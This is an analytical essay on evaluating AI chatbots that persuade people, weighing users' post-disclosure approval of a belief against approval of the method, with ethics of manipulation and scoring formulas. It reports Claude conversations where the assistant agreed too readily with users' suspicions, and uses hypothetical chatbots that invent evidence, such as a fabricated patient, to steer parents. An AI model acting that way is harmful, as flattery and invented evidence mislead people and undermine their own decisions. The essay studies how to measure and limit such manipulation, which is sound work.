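Outside experiments, people usually rate a chatbot without being told how it may have persuaded them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied how such ratings relate to harm. The researchers, two of them at Anthropic, used automated tools to analyze 1.5 million conversations with Claude, looking for ones that could distort a person's beliefs, replace their moral judgments or lead them to act against their own values. The most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

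They then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three harms received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Approval was also above average when the transcript contained signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief because of the AI, but well below average when it contained signs that the user had acted against their values.

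In the main sample, users who had adopted a false belief usually kept believing it, sometimes even after ending a relationship or losing money over it. But users who had sent AI-drafted messages to partners or relatives often regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". This is probably because a message soon gets an angry reply or no reply at all, while someone who believes in a secret plot may never meet evidence they accept. The difference in approval also comes partly from how actions were labeled, since the automated tools often used regret as one of the signs that an action was harmful.

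A thumbs-up is an imprecise measure of both belief endorsement and method endorsement because it covers the whole conversation, including parts unrelated to the belief, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a better answer. In these conversations, Claude mostly agreed too readily with what users already suspected, and it rarely invented evidence. It usually wasn't trying to change anyone's mind, but this report still counts it as a persuader when the conversation changed what someone believed.

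Even so, the findings of Sharma and colleagues suggest a case that the clinic could easily misread. A user who has come to believe something false may stand by the belief and also like how the AI discussed it. B and M would then both be high, but only because the user lacks the information that would lower them. Agreement between the ratings is therefore reassuring only if users have learned enough about both the method and the facts.

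### How strongly B and M are likely to be correlated

None of these studies measured both belief endorsement (B) and method endorsement (M) after disclosure, so they can't show how strongly the two are correlated. The averages are consistent with a wide range of correlations. In the book experiment, 126 of the 152 people (83%) who first kept a book from the covert chatbot kept it again after disclosure. Suppose 40% of the 152, an invented figure, had also said they approved of how the chatbot advised them. The share who both kept the book again and approved of the method could then be anywhere from 23% to 40%.

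For two yes-or-no answers, the correlation is

(*p* − *b* × *m*) / √(*b*(1 − *b*) × *m*(1 − *m*)),

where *b* is the share who kept the book, *m* is the share who approved of the method, and *p* is the share who did both. With *b* = 0.83 and *m* = 0.40, *p* is at most 0.40, if everyone who approved also kept the book. It is at least 0.23, because the two shares add up to 1.23 and so must overlap by that much. The correlation could therefore be anywhere from about −0.55 to 0.37.

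In all of these cases, at least 43% of the group would, like the mother, keep the result while rejecting the method. If 95% had approved of the method instead, at most 5% would. Most people kept their books, but that fits both possibilities, so it can't show that people accepted the steering.

A positive correlation still seems more likely than a negative one. In the study by Smith and colleagues, disclosure lowered people's opinion of the advice and their intention to act on it. Someone who feels deceived has a reason to doubt the conclusion as well as the method. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that people who already favor a policy tend to be more accepting of how a campaign promotes it. But the fall in both averages in the Smith study doesn't show that the same people lowered both ratings. Some may have lost respect for the advice while others gave up their plans to act on it.

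The strength of the correlation probably depends on what the disclosure reveals. In the book experiment, readers learned about a hidden motive that didn't make the book any worse, and most kept the book. In the conspiracy experiments, people learned that some of the evidence was false, and the increase in their belief disappeared. Method endorsement (M) would probably be low in both cases, but belief endorsement (B) would be low only in the second.

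A team that tests honest persuaders alongside ones that invent evidence for false conclusions should find a strong correlation between belief endorsement and method endorsement, but it may find almost none if all the persuaders it tests argue accurately and vary in how secretive they are. A correlation measured on one set of persuaders might not hold for another set, or for the same persuader after training has changed its methods.

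If the researchers in the book experiment had asked those 152 people one more question after the debrief, whether they approved of the chatbot's methods, they could have estimated how strongly approval correlated with keeping the book. With that many people, the standard error would be about 0.08, small enough to tell a weak correlation from a strong one.

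## Deciding whether a good result can make up for a bad method

The mother keeps the belief but rejects the method. A team that meets many people like her has to decide how good or bad such a case is before choosing a formula. *Compensation* means letting a high value of one rating make up for a low value of the other. A plain average allows this, so her 0.9 for belief endorsement (B) partly makes up for her 0.2 for method endorsement (M). Whether that is acceptable is a moral question, and philosophers who write about manipulation have long argued over a similar one.

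The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) distinguishes several ways in which manipulation could be wrong. If it is *absolutely* wrong, no benefit can justify it. If it is *pro tanto* wrong, it always counts against an action, but other considerations may outweigh it. If it is only *prima facie* wrong, we should presume it is wrong, but in some cases, such as a feint in a football match, it is not wrong at all.

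The absolute view suggests a *gate*, a rule that gives no credit for B unless M reaches a set level. The pro tanto view suggests a weighted average, in which a low M reduces the score but a high B can outweigh it. On the prima facie view, someone first has to decide whether a trick is objectionable at all. M partly captures this judgment, since a parent who sees nothing wrong with a joke that put her at ease won't mark the chatbot down for it. But M only measures whether she objects, so it can miss cases where a persuader wrongs someone who doesn't mind.

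### Approval of the method as a requirement

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weak points in how they decide. They argue that the basic harm is to the decision process rather than the outcome, so a manipulator who gets people to eat better and exercise still harms them. They imagine someone who has fought a bad habit all their life and one day finds it gone. That person would be happy, but might also be confused and suspicious about what had changed them. If they are right about the harm, the mother's doctor can't repair it by confirming that the vaccine is a good idea, because the chatbot still kept her from deciding based on real evidence.

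Another argument, which draws on Kant, is about how the manipulator treats the person. The philosopher Claudia Mills, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says that a manipulator uses reasons as "causal levers", so a bad reason will do as well as a good one if it works. Massimo Renzo adds that manipulators use people's own reasoning for the manipulator's ends. The mother may have reasoned well from the story of the dead patient, and the trick depended on her doing so. On this argument, the chatbot used her even if the outcome was good.

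Few philosophers conclude that manipulation is always wrong. The encyclopedia's counterexample is an interrogator who can save a city by manipulating a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. Susser and colleagues also accept that saving a life could outweigh the harm of manipulation, though they expect such cases to be rare. Their argument therefore supports a heavy penalty for bad methods rather than an absolute ban.

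The better argument for a gate may be practical. If a trick is justified in one conversation out of ten thousand, a gate would score that conversation wrongly. Allowing exceptions could cause many more errors, because the people who decide what counts as an exception are often the ones who want the belief to spread. Susser and colleagues similarly say there is little reason to believe that online manipulators have our best interests at heart.

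### The method as one cost among others

Compensation looks most reasonable when the trick is mild and the stakes are high. Suppose the clinic's chatbot uses people's tendency to follow a majority by opening with the true statement that most parents there choose the vaccine. Susser and colleagues list this "bandwagon effect" as a bias that manipulators can exploit. After the debrief, a father gives the method 0.45 and the belief 0.95, because he is relieved that his daughter will be protected against cancer. With a gate at 0.5, the method rating reduces his conversation's score to zero, the same score as a conversation that left him with a belief he now rejects. Franklin and colleagues similarly warn that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strongly held ordinary preference.

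The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. A friend manipulates her into staying away. Most people would probably forgive the trick because it helps her carry out her own decision, but honest help would still have been better. A weighted average fits both judgments, because a trick can get a decent score but an honest conversation with the same B always gets a higher one. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, raises the possibility that a public health campaign's benefits outweigh its manipulative methods, but leaves open whether that would be legitimate.

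Some philosophers doubt that manipulation usually does much harm. Sarah Buss argues that it is often benign and even valuable, for example in courtship. Shlomo Cohen argues that it is not even typically bad, because it smooths over so much social awkwardness. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that someone can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so researchers would have to test whether manipulative technology reduces autonomy. A gate also needs a clear line between acceptable and unacceptable methods. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, Jones and Bergen (2024) suspect that there is no clear line in many cases, such as when a persuader selects true facts that favor its side.

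However, the argument from high stakes doesn't really support an ordinary weighted average. B measures how firmly someone stands by a belief, not how much the belief matters. A B of 0.9 for someone's choice of e-book adds as much to the score as a B of 0.9 for a parent's choice to vaccinate, so the average would offset a trick equally in both cases. To reflect the stakes, the formula would need a third input, and whoever owns the persuader shouldn't supply it.

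### Requiring both

A designer can also decide that neither rating can make up for the other. A surgeon, for example, must both get the patient's consent and perform the operation well, and doing one doesn't excuse failing at the other. Persuasion may likewise have separate requirements for the belief and the method. The combined score could then be the lower of the two ratings, or the formula could require each rating to reach a minimum.

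The philosopher John Christman, in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, may seem to support this answer, because he argues that whether an attitude is truly someone's own depends partly on its history. He describes a woman who discovers that she is devoted to a revolution only because she was once kidnapped and tortured, and that she had suppressed the memory. If learning this would make her disavow her devotion, she is not autonomous with respect to it.

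But Christman's test applies to the attitude, not its history. He says people can think their upbringing was too restrictive and still accept the character it gave them. Similarly, the mother passes if she is furious about the invented patient but still stands by her view of the vaccine. So the test corresponds to B alone, collected after disclosure. M matters only if the method makes her doubt the belief.

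An earlier version of his condition, quoted in Mele's *History and Personal Autonomy* (1993), is closer to requiring both. A person fails it if they resisted the way a desire developed, or would have resisted if they had paid attention to that process. The mother would presumably have objected if she had known that the patient was invented, so she fails the earlier version but passes the later one.

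Christman's later test is also easy to pass. People can have regrets and mixed feelings about an attitude as long as they don't feel deeply alienated from it. Quante (2013), in *Autonomous by Default*, objects that Christman gives no criteria for cases between deep alienation and wholehearted endorsement, and many slider ratings would fall in that range. The definition Quante quotes from Christman's 2009 book also covers "basic organizing values and commitments", so it doesn't clearly apply to a single belief about a vaccine. But its requirement that people reflect "over a variety of conditions" does carry over well, and is a reason to collect B more than once.

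A designer who accepts Christman's view still has a reason to collect M. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes the objection that manipulation can distort people's reflection as much as their everyday decisions. Suppose the chatbot also persuaded the mother that good parents never go back on a medical decision. She might then give a high B after the debrief for that reason alone. Christman requires that reflection be free of such distortions. The designer can't tell from B whether hers was, but a low M would at least be a warning that it might not have been.

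### Three test cases

The answers differ for a true belief reached through a trick, a false belief reached through open argument, and a belief that someone asked a persuader to give them by hidden means. The mother's two mixed outcomes are examples of the first two. For the third, suppose a man who has tried and failed six times to quit smoking asks a coaching app to convince him that he can quit. He tells the app to use whatever works and not to explain how. All the ratings below are invented.

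| Case | B | M | B, if M is at least 0.5 | Average | Lower rating | B alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True belief, invented patient | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| False belief, open argument, allergy still unknown | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Same belief, after the doctor finds the allergy | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Hidden influence on request, he later approves | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
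| Hidden influence on request, he later objects | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

The formulas' scores vary most for the invented-patient conversation, from 0 to 0.9. Someone with a firm opinion about how that conversation should score can therefore rule out most of the formulas.

When a chatbot argues openly for a false belief, the right result depends on whether the score is meant to judge the chatbot's conduct or the outcome for the mother. A score of 0.2 is fair for the outcome but harsh for the conduct, because the chatbot could not have known about an allergy that nobody had found. The average gives this conversation the same score as the one with the invented patient, which is hard to defend for either purpose. Before the doctor finds the allergy, every formula gives 0.9, because B measures endorsement and not truth. Changing the rule on compensation can't fix that; it takes a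 separate check of the facts.

The smoker's case is harder. Klenk mentions people who willingly adopt health assistants that use manipulative tactics, and asks whether consent can make manipulation permissible. The answer depends partly on how manipulation is defined. The political theorist Robert Goodin, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, counts an influence as manipulative only if it is deceptive and goes against the person's presumed will. The smoker asked for the app's influence, so by Goodin's test it isn't manipulating him. It is manipulating him by the definition of Susser and colleagues, because he can't see what is influencing him. They also hold that manipulating people toward goals they chose themselves still harms them.

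Using M leaves the judgment to the smoker, but he can only give an informed rating after a disclosure that he asked not to have. He may also stop believing he can quit if he learns that the app exaggerated his chances. The developer could agree with him at the start to disclose everything once he has gone a year without smoking. If he then objects to the app's methods, his earlier consent should count for something, but he gave it without knowing that the app might, for example, invent messages from former smokers. His later rating seems the better guide for judging techniques he had no reason to expect.

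### A constraint with a tolerance

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose a different structure. They argue that AI systems inevitably shape what people want, so a system should maximize an estimate of a person's well-being only within limits on how it changes that person. One of these limits is *reflective endorsement*. In slightly simplified notation, a system may follow a policy only if

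*D*(*τ*; *θ*) < *ε*.

Here *τ* is the whole course of events, including what the system did and how the person's beliefs and preferences changed. *θ* is the person's preferences at the end, *D* is their dissatisfaction when they look back from that point, and *ε* is the tolerance. Dissatisfaction below *ε* carries no penalty, and no gain in well-being can make up for dissatisfaction above it. This is a *constraint*, a requirement that one quantity stay within a limit while the system maximizes another.

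*D* is high when the person would have preferred a readily available alternative to what happened. The chatbot could easily have had the same conversation with the mother without inventing a patient, so *D* would probably be high even though she likes her decision. In the allergy case, nobody knew enough to offer her a better conversation, so *D* could be low. *D* therefore separates the two cases better than an average does. But *D* is one judgment about everything that happened, so it doesn't show whether someone objects to the belief or to the method.

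The constraint also applies to each course of events, not to an average over people. If the clinic required only that the average M be at least 0.6, nine parents at 0.8 and one at 0.1 would pass with 0.73. A high B still couldn't make up for a low M under that rule, but the nine parents' high scores would make up for the low score of the parent whom the chatbot treated worst.

Kanwal and Tran guard against manipulation by limiting how much and how fast a system may change someone's preferences. At each step, they measure the distance between the preferences expected with the AI and those expected under a baseline, such as minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor. Each distance must stay below a maximum, and the sum of the distances must stay within an overall limit.

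The choice of baseline can decide the result. Suppose the clinic applies the idea by measuring parents' agreement with vaccination once and allowing a difference of up to 20 points. Parents average 75 after talking with the chatbot, 30 after reading a leaflet and 60 after talking with a nurse. The chatbot's 45-point difference from the leaflet exceeds the limit, but its 15-point difference from the nurse does not.

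This limit doesn't account for how the change came about, so a lie that moves parents by 10 points passes, while honest evidence that moves them by 45 fails. The formula also compares expected preferences, so changes in opposite directions can cancel out. The limit therefore can't replace M, though it could catch a persuader that changes people far more than anyone intended.

Another of their constraints is that a system must not, on average, increase the error in the beliefs that people's preferences rest on. This would count against the invented patient if the clinic treats the mother's belief in the story as one of those beliefs. It could also detect some false beliefs that people endorse wholeheartedly, which neither B nor M can do. Kanwal and Tran advise caution where reliable evidence is limited.

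They acknowledge that they leave the measurement open. They don't specify how to elicit *D*, which parts of the past count as revisable, or how to weigh someone's short-term wants against their deeper values. They also set no values for the tolerance or the influence budget, and don't say how to measure distance or factual error. A clinic that adopted the framework would have to make all of these choices itself, including the date on which a parent looks back.

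### Who should set the trade-off

The formula needs a number for this trade-off, and the developer usually sets it by default. Developers know their systems best, but a company whose clients pay it to change people's minds has a reason to give method endorsement a low weight.

A regulator is less likely to have that interest and can apply the same minimum to every company. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposes a right against manipulation and thinks an approximate definition would be enough for the law. A regulator could start with acts that are easy to identify, such as inventing patients, and leave milder tricks to the score. It could also represent people who don't take part in the conversation, such as the daughter who gets the injection when only her mother rates the belief and the method.

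The people whose minds the persuader changes have the best claim to decide how much a bad method matters, since any wrong is done mainly to them. Klenk cites studies by Osman and Bechlivanidis, who found that people's judgments of how serious manipulation is vary with the context, so the weight that parents at a clinic give to a bad method may not suit people shopping for books. Klenk also imagines an AI that changes what its users count as manipulation, until they accept covert influence as legitimate persuasion. The weights should therefore come from parents who haven't recently talked with the persuader.

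Regulators could reasonably forbid the worst methods. People similar to those the persuader will talk to could then set the trade-off between method and result for the remaining methods, and the developer could publish the resulting formula.

### Finding weights from people's choices

Asking people directly how much weight to give B would probably produce arbitrary numbers. The clinic could instead describe pairs of conversations and ask parents which kind they would want to have with a chatbot. No published study appears to have tried the proposal below with these two ratings.

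The descriptions should come from real conversations that other parents have already rated after disclosure. One might read, "The chatbot exaggerated how common the disease is. The parent was annoyed to find out but still thinks vaccinating was right." Each description has a known B and M, but the parents choosing between descriptions don't see these scores. Asking them about a future conversation keeps them from excusing a trick just because it turned out well for them.

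A standard way to analyze such choices is logistic regression, which here would estimate

log-odds of choosing the first conversation = *a* × (difference in B) + *c* × (difference in M).

The weight on B is then *a*/(*a* + *c*). If *a* = 3 and *c* = 2, B gets a weight of 0.6 and M gets 0.4. With those values, about 48% of parents would choose a conversation with B = 0.9 and M = 0.2 over one with B = 0.6 and M = 0.7.

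This equation assumes that a high B can make up for a low M, so the clinic has to test that assumption separately. Some pairs should compare a conversation that has a very low M and a B close to 1 with an honest one that has a much lower B. If 60 out of 100 parents reject the invented patient however good the result, and the other 40 accept it when B is high enough, the regression will still produce a single weight, which will describe neither group.

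The format of the question can matter too. In their review of research on preferences, Kanwal and Tran note that people express different preferences depending on whether they choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. The clinic could ask a random half of the parents to choose between two conversations at a time and the other half to rate each conversation separately. If the two groups' answers imply weights of 0.6 and 0.3, the clinic should report how its chatbots rank under both.

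When parents disagree as sharply as the 60 and the 40, the clinic could also ask each parent before the conversation which techniques are off limits. The chatbot would then tell no emotional stories to a parent who rules them out. A parent who says "whatever works" would be in much the same position as the smoker.

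## Combination rules and how they rank the same persuaders

Once the clinic decides how far a good result may make up for a bad method, it needs a formula that matches that decision. Suppose it has tested four chatbots, P1 to P4, on similar groups of parents. The table gives each chatbot's average belief endorsement (B) and method endorsement (M), in that order, and its score under several rules. All the ratings are invented.

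| Rule | P1 (0.90, 0.20) | P2 (0.60, 0.60) | P3 (0.30, 0.95) | P4 (0.70, 0.50) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, 0.7 on B | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.64 | P1 |
| Weighted sum, 0.5 on B | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.60 | P3 |
| Product | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.35 | P2 |
| Geometric mean, 0.7 on B | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.63 | P4 |
| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.50 | P2 |
| B, if M is at least 0.5 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.70 | P4 |
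| B, if M is at least 0.6 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 | P2 |
| M, if B is at least 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.50 | P2 |

None of the four chatbots beats another on both ratings, so the choice between them depends on the formula, and each ranks first under at least one formula.

### Weighted sums

The weighted sum is

score = *w* × B + (1 − *w*) × M,

where *w* is a number from 0 to 1. It allows full compensation. At equal weights, a chatbot that loses 0.3 on M can win it all back with 0.3 on B. A gain of 0.1 in B always adds 0.1 × *w*, however low M is.

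The weight therefore sets how much of a gain in one rating makes up for a loss in the other. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide for people who rank countries on several measures, distinguishes this meaning of a weight from importance. With a *w* of 0.7, a gain of 0.3 in B makes up for a loss of 0.7 in M. The clinic may not have meant to accept that trade when it called the belief "more important".

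P1 wins when *w* is above 0.60, P3 wins when it is below about 0.53, and P4 wins in between. P2 doesn't win at any weight. A chatbot that behaved like P4 in 78% of conversations and like P3 in the other 22% would average 0.61 on B and 0.60 on M, slightly better than P2. Its weighted sum always lies between those of P4 and P3, so at least one of them beats P2. A clinic that likes P2 for being decent on both ratings can't make it rank first by adjusting *w*.

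A sum also assumes that the value of a better method doesn't depend on what the person ends up believing. The OECD handbook describes such independence as unrealistic for ecosystems, where acidifying pollutants together can harm plants more than the sum of their separate effects. Parents may see a similar interaction here, for example if they think an honest conversation is worth little when it leaves them with a belief they reject.

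### Products and the minimum

With the product, B × M, a high rating on one measure only partly makes up for a low rating on the other, and if either rating is 0, the product is 0. A chatbot with an M of 0.20 can't score above 0.20 even with a perfect B, so it always ranks below P2, which scores 0.36. With an equal-weight sum, the same chatbot would tie with P2 if its B were perfect.

The *weighted geometric mean* adds weights to the product:

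score = B^*w* × M^(1 − *w*).

At *w* = 0.5, this rule is the square root of the product, so it ranks chatbots in the same order as the product does. At *w* = 0.7, it ranks P4 first, while the weighted sum with the same weight ranks P1 first.

The OECD handbook calls the geometric mean an in-between solution and compares two imaginary countries, one with values of 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators and the other with four values of 6. Their ordinary averages are both 6, but their geometric means are 2.14 and 6. Raising one of the low values from 1 to 2 increases the first country's score by 19%, while raising a 6 to 7 increases the other's by only 4%. A given increase therefore raises a geometric mean most when it is made to the lowest value. P1's product would rise by 0.09 if its M improved by 0.1, but by only 0.02 if its B did.

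The minimum takes this further:

score = the lower of B and M.

The minimum rule counts only the lower rating, so a higher rating on the other measure cannot compensate for it. A chatbot with a B of 0.60 and an M of 1.00 would tie with P2, although it is better on one rating and equal on the other. The clinic can use the higher rating to break such ties.

The choice of scale affects these rules differently. Suppose B comes from a slider and M from a seven-point question, and an analyst divides the M answers by 7 instead of subtracting 1 and dividing by 6. Complete disapproval then scores 0.14 instead of 0, while complete approval still scores 1. The equal-weight sum now picks P4 instead of P3, because M covers a shorter range and so has less influence. The product also switches to P4, from P2. Multiplying every M by the same number would not change the product's ranking, but the new scale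 also adds a constant to every M, which helps the chatbots with the lowest M most.

The position of zero therefore matters a great deal when scores are multiplied. In one of the OECD handbook's examples, Singapore has the lowest average schooling of the countries compared, at 7.1 years. It scores 0 if the figures are rescaled so that the lowest country gets 0 and the highest gets 1, but 0.59 if each figure is divided by the leader's. Multiplying the first version by other scores would reduce Singapore's whole score to 0 because it came last in that group. The clinic should likewise tie 0 to a fixed answer, such as complete rejection, rather than to the worst chatbot it tested.

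The minimum compares B with M directly, so it requires a 0.5 on one to be as good as a 0.5 on the other. Putting both on a scale from 0 to 1 doesn't ensure this. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *FACES* that this is true of their own scores.

Their study is a rare comparison of such rules on the same real data, which came from a chatbot that supports people in distress. Automated tools gave each reply five scores, including one for its support strategy and one for the quality of the final response. The researchers used each of four rules to select the best quarter of 1,829 replies. They counted a selected reply as a critical failure if its strategy or final response scored in the bottom quarter of all replies. An ordinary average selected 11 critical failures among 457 replies, or 2.4%. The geometric mean, the minimum and a partial product selected none.

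The partial product averaged three of the scores and multiplied the result by the strategy and response scores. Ren and colleagues call this a gate, although it has no cutoff. It also selected the replies with the highest average strategy and response scores, as expected from a formula that multiplies by those two. The same scores defined a failure, so the comparison confirms that the formulas behave as the arithmetic predicts but provides little evidence about whether users would agree.

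The difference was smaller when choosing the best of about five replies to the same message. The ordinary average ranked a failure first for 14.9% of messages, and the partial product for 11.1%. The gap may have narrowed because some messages had only poor replies, so no formula could have ranked a good one first.

### Gates, strict priority and constraints

A gate on M gives

score = B if M ≥ *m*, and 0 otherwise,

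where *m* is the cutoff. Below the cutoff, no B can compensate for the method. Above it, M has no effect, so P4 at 0.50 gets the same treatment as a chatbot at 0.95. The OECD handbook notes this loss of information for thresholds in general: with a cutoff 20% above the mean, a country 30% above and one 25% above count as equal.

Rescaling M changes nothing if the cutoff still corresponds to the same answer, and rescaling B doesn't change the order of the chatbots that pass.

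A gate on B reverses the roles:

score = M if B ≥ *b*, and 0 otherwise.

This rule suits a team that mainly wants to compare how persuaders behave but doesn't want to credit a method that leaves people with beliefs they reject. With a cutoff of 0.5, it excludes P3 and picks P2. It would also give no credit to the honest chatbot in the allergy case, even though the chatbot wasn't at fault for the mother's B of 0.2.

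*Strict priority* ranks chatbots by one rating and uses the other only to break ties. It picks P3 if M comes first and P1 if B does. The two ratings don't need a common scale, because the rule only uses the order of chatbots on each. But exact ties are rare on a slider, so with M first, a chatbot with an M of 0.951 would beat one with an M of 0.950 however much worse its B was.

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) softens strict priority with a tolerance. Applied here, the clinic would keep every chatbot whose M is within the tolerance of the best M, then pick the one with the highest B. With a tolerance of 0.35, it would keep P2 and P3 and pick P2. With a tolerance of 0.45, it would also keep P4 and pick that instead. Skalse and colleagues see it as an advantage that users don't need to know beforehand what level is achievable, since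 the tolerance is measured from the best available option.

That advantage has a side effect when comparing finished chatbots, because removing one can change how the others rank. If the clinic withdraws P3, the best remaining M is P2's 0.60, and a tolerance of 0.35 now admits any chatbot with an M above 0.25. P4 therefore beats P2, even though neither has changed and P3 wasn't going to win. A fixed gate avoids this problem.

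A constraint has a fixed level too, but it usually applies to an average:

maximize average B, subject to average M ≥ *m*.

A constraint on average M doesn't allow a high B to compensate for an average M below the level. When choosing one of the four chatbots, it gives the same answer as a gate on M. The two rules differ when a system can vary its behavior. With the level at 0.60, the mixture of P4 and P3 meets the constraint exactly and beats P2 on B. The mixture behaves like P4 in most of its conversations, though P4 alone would fail the constraint.

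Researchers who train language models often use constraints of this kind. *Safe RLHF* (2023), which maximizes helpfulness while limiting harm, applies its limit to the average because it is so hard to guarantee that every possible reply is safe. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, describe a drawback of using the average. In their example, any reply with a harm score above 0 is unsafe. A model that gives one reply scoring −10 and another scoring 5 averages −2.5 and passes, although the second reply is unsafe. In one of their experiments, the starting model met the limit on average even though nearly half of its replies were unsafe.

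Their alternative counts only violations. For the clinic, this would mean keeping the average of

max(0, *m* − M)

as low as possible. A parent above the level contributes zero, so her high rating can't offset anyone else's low one. In the earlier case of nine parents at 0.8 and one at 0.1, the average M of 0.73 passes a level of 0.6. The average shortfall is 0.05, and all of it comes from the parent whom the chatbot treated worst.

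The next table gives the value of a 0.1 improvement to P4, which starts at B = 0.70 and M = 0.50.

| Rule | Score gain if B rises by 0.1 | Score gain if M rises by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, 0.7 on B | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Product | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Geometric mean, equal weights | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0.10 |
| B, if M is at least 0.5 | 0.10 | 0 |
| B, if M is at least 0.6 | 0 | 0.70 |
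| M, if B is at least 0.5 | 0 | 0.10 |

With a gate at 0.6, improving P4's method doesn't raise its score until M reaches the cutoff, when the score rises by the full 0.70. Strict priority with M first would reward any increase in M, however small, that moved P4 past a competitor. Under a constraint, extra M helps only when the limit is forcing the system to give up B. In the mixture of P4 and P3, each 0.01 of spare M would allow a little more of P4's behavior and raise B by about 0.009.

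A team can avoid a gate's sudden jump by counting none of B when M is below 0.4, all of it when M is above 0.6, and a rising share in between. P4 would then get half of its B, or 0.35. Between 0.4 and 0.6, though, a higher B can again make up for a lower M.

### Combining person by person

The tables combine each chatbot's average B with its average M. The clinic could instead combine each parent's two ratings and then average the results. The order doesn't affect a weighted sum, but under the other rules it can change both the scores and the ranking.

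Suppose half of a chatbot's users give ratings of (1, 0) and the other half give (0, 1). Both averages are 0.5, and their product is 0.25. But every user's own product is 0, because nobody endorsed both the belief and the method. In general,

average of B × M = (average B) × (average M) + covariance of B and M,

where the covariance is the correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations. Here it is −0.25, which cancels the 0.25 exactly.

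In the earlier example based on the book experiment, 83% of people kept their book and a hypothetical 40% approved of the method, so multiplying the averages gives 0.33. Multiplying each person's two scores and then averaging gives the share who did both, which could be anywhere from 0.23 to 0.40. A team that records only the averages can't calculate that share.

P2 also may not deserve its win. Its averages of 0.60 could mean that every parent gave 0.6 for both ratings, or that half gave (1.0, 0.2) and half gave (0.2, 1.0). In the second case, P2's person-by-person product is only 0.20, and P4 would win with 0.35 if its parents all gave (0.7, 0.5).

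*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives an example where the preferred option flips in the same way. One option yields either (3, 0) or (0, 3) with equal probability, and the other always yields (1, 1). Multiplying the averages favors the first option by 2.25 to 1, while averaging the products favors the second by 1 to 0. The survey recommends averaging before combining when results add up over time for the same user, and combining before averaging when each episode involves a different user.

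*It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the distinction with a company that edits many videos and a patient who undergoes a treatment once. The company cares about its average costs and speed, but the patient cares about her own outcome, and a good average over other patients doesn't help her. The clinic's parents are in the patient's position, so the clinic should combine B and M for each parent first.

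A companion chatbot that talks with the same person for months is a mixed case. A developer could average each user's ratings over many conversations, combine that user's two averages, and only then average over users. This lets a good week make up for a bad one without letting one user's satisfaction make up for another's mistreatment. But some harms happen in a single conversation. Mertens and colleagues argue that one problem can need several timescales, as with workers handling toxic substances, who can suffer from one large dose or from small doses over months. A companion app might need both a limit on its worst conversation and a score for the month.

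### Noise at a cutoff

A gate at 0.60 passes a chatbot with a measured M of 0.60 and fails one with 0.59, although the clinic can't measure M that precisely. If parents' ratings have a standard deviation of 0.3, the average of 100 ratings has a standard error of 0.3/√100, or 0.03. A chatbot whose true M is 0.57 passes the gate about 16% of the time. P2, whose true M is exactly 0.60, fails it half the time.

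Testing more chatbots makes at least one wrong pass more likely. If the clinic tests 20 chatbots with a true M of 0.57, each on its own 100 parents, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.84^20, or about 97%. Using 400 parents per chatbot would cut each one's chance of passing from 16% to 2.3%, but the chance that at least one passes would still be about 37%.

The chatbots that pass also have measured scores that are too high on average. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), which studies language models that repeatedly propose changes to themselves, calculates that when a candidate whose true value is one standard error below the line passes, its measured value is too high by an average of 1.53 standard errors. For the clinic that is about 0.046, so a chatbot with a true M of 0.57 would have an average measured M of 0.616 when it passes.

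Whether this overstatement matters depends on the decision. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which covers experiments that compare several versions of something, notes that the loss from a wrong choice depends only on which version the experimenter picks, not on its estimated value. A clinic that only wants the best of its chatbots loses nothing from an inflated score if the chatbot with that score really is the best. The overstatement can matter for a gate, which compares the estimate with a fixed standard, and for a published score.

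Small samples make it easier for bad chatbots to pass. With 25 parents instead of 100, the chatbot at 0.57 passes about 31% of the time. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) describes this as a general property of cutoffs on raw scores, which admit too many members of the group with noisier measurements. Evaluators can counter it by moving each estimate toward the overall average, and the noisiest ones furthest.

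Checking results as they arrive has a similar effect. *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps* (2026) tests rules for admitting "skills", which are add-ons for AI agents. Repeating a standard significance test after every new test variant let in up to 34.5% of useless skills, while a single test at a size fixed in advance let in about 5%. Methods designed for continuous checking let in at most 5.1%. But when the comparison scores came from an older version of the model, all the methods let in 65% to 99%. A clinic that judges a new chatbot against last year's neutral group could make the same mistake.

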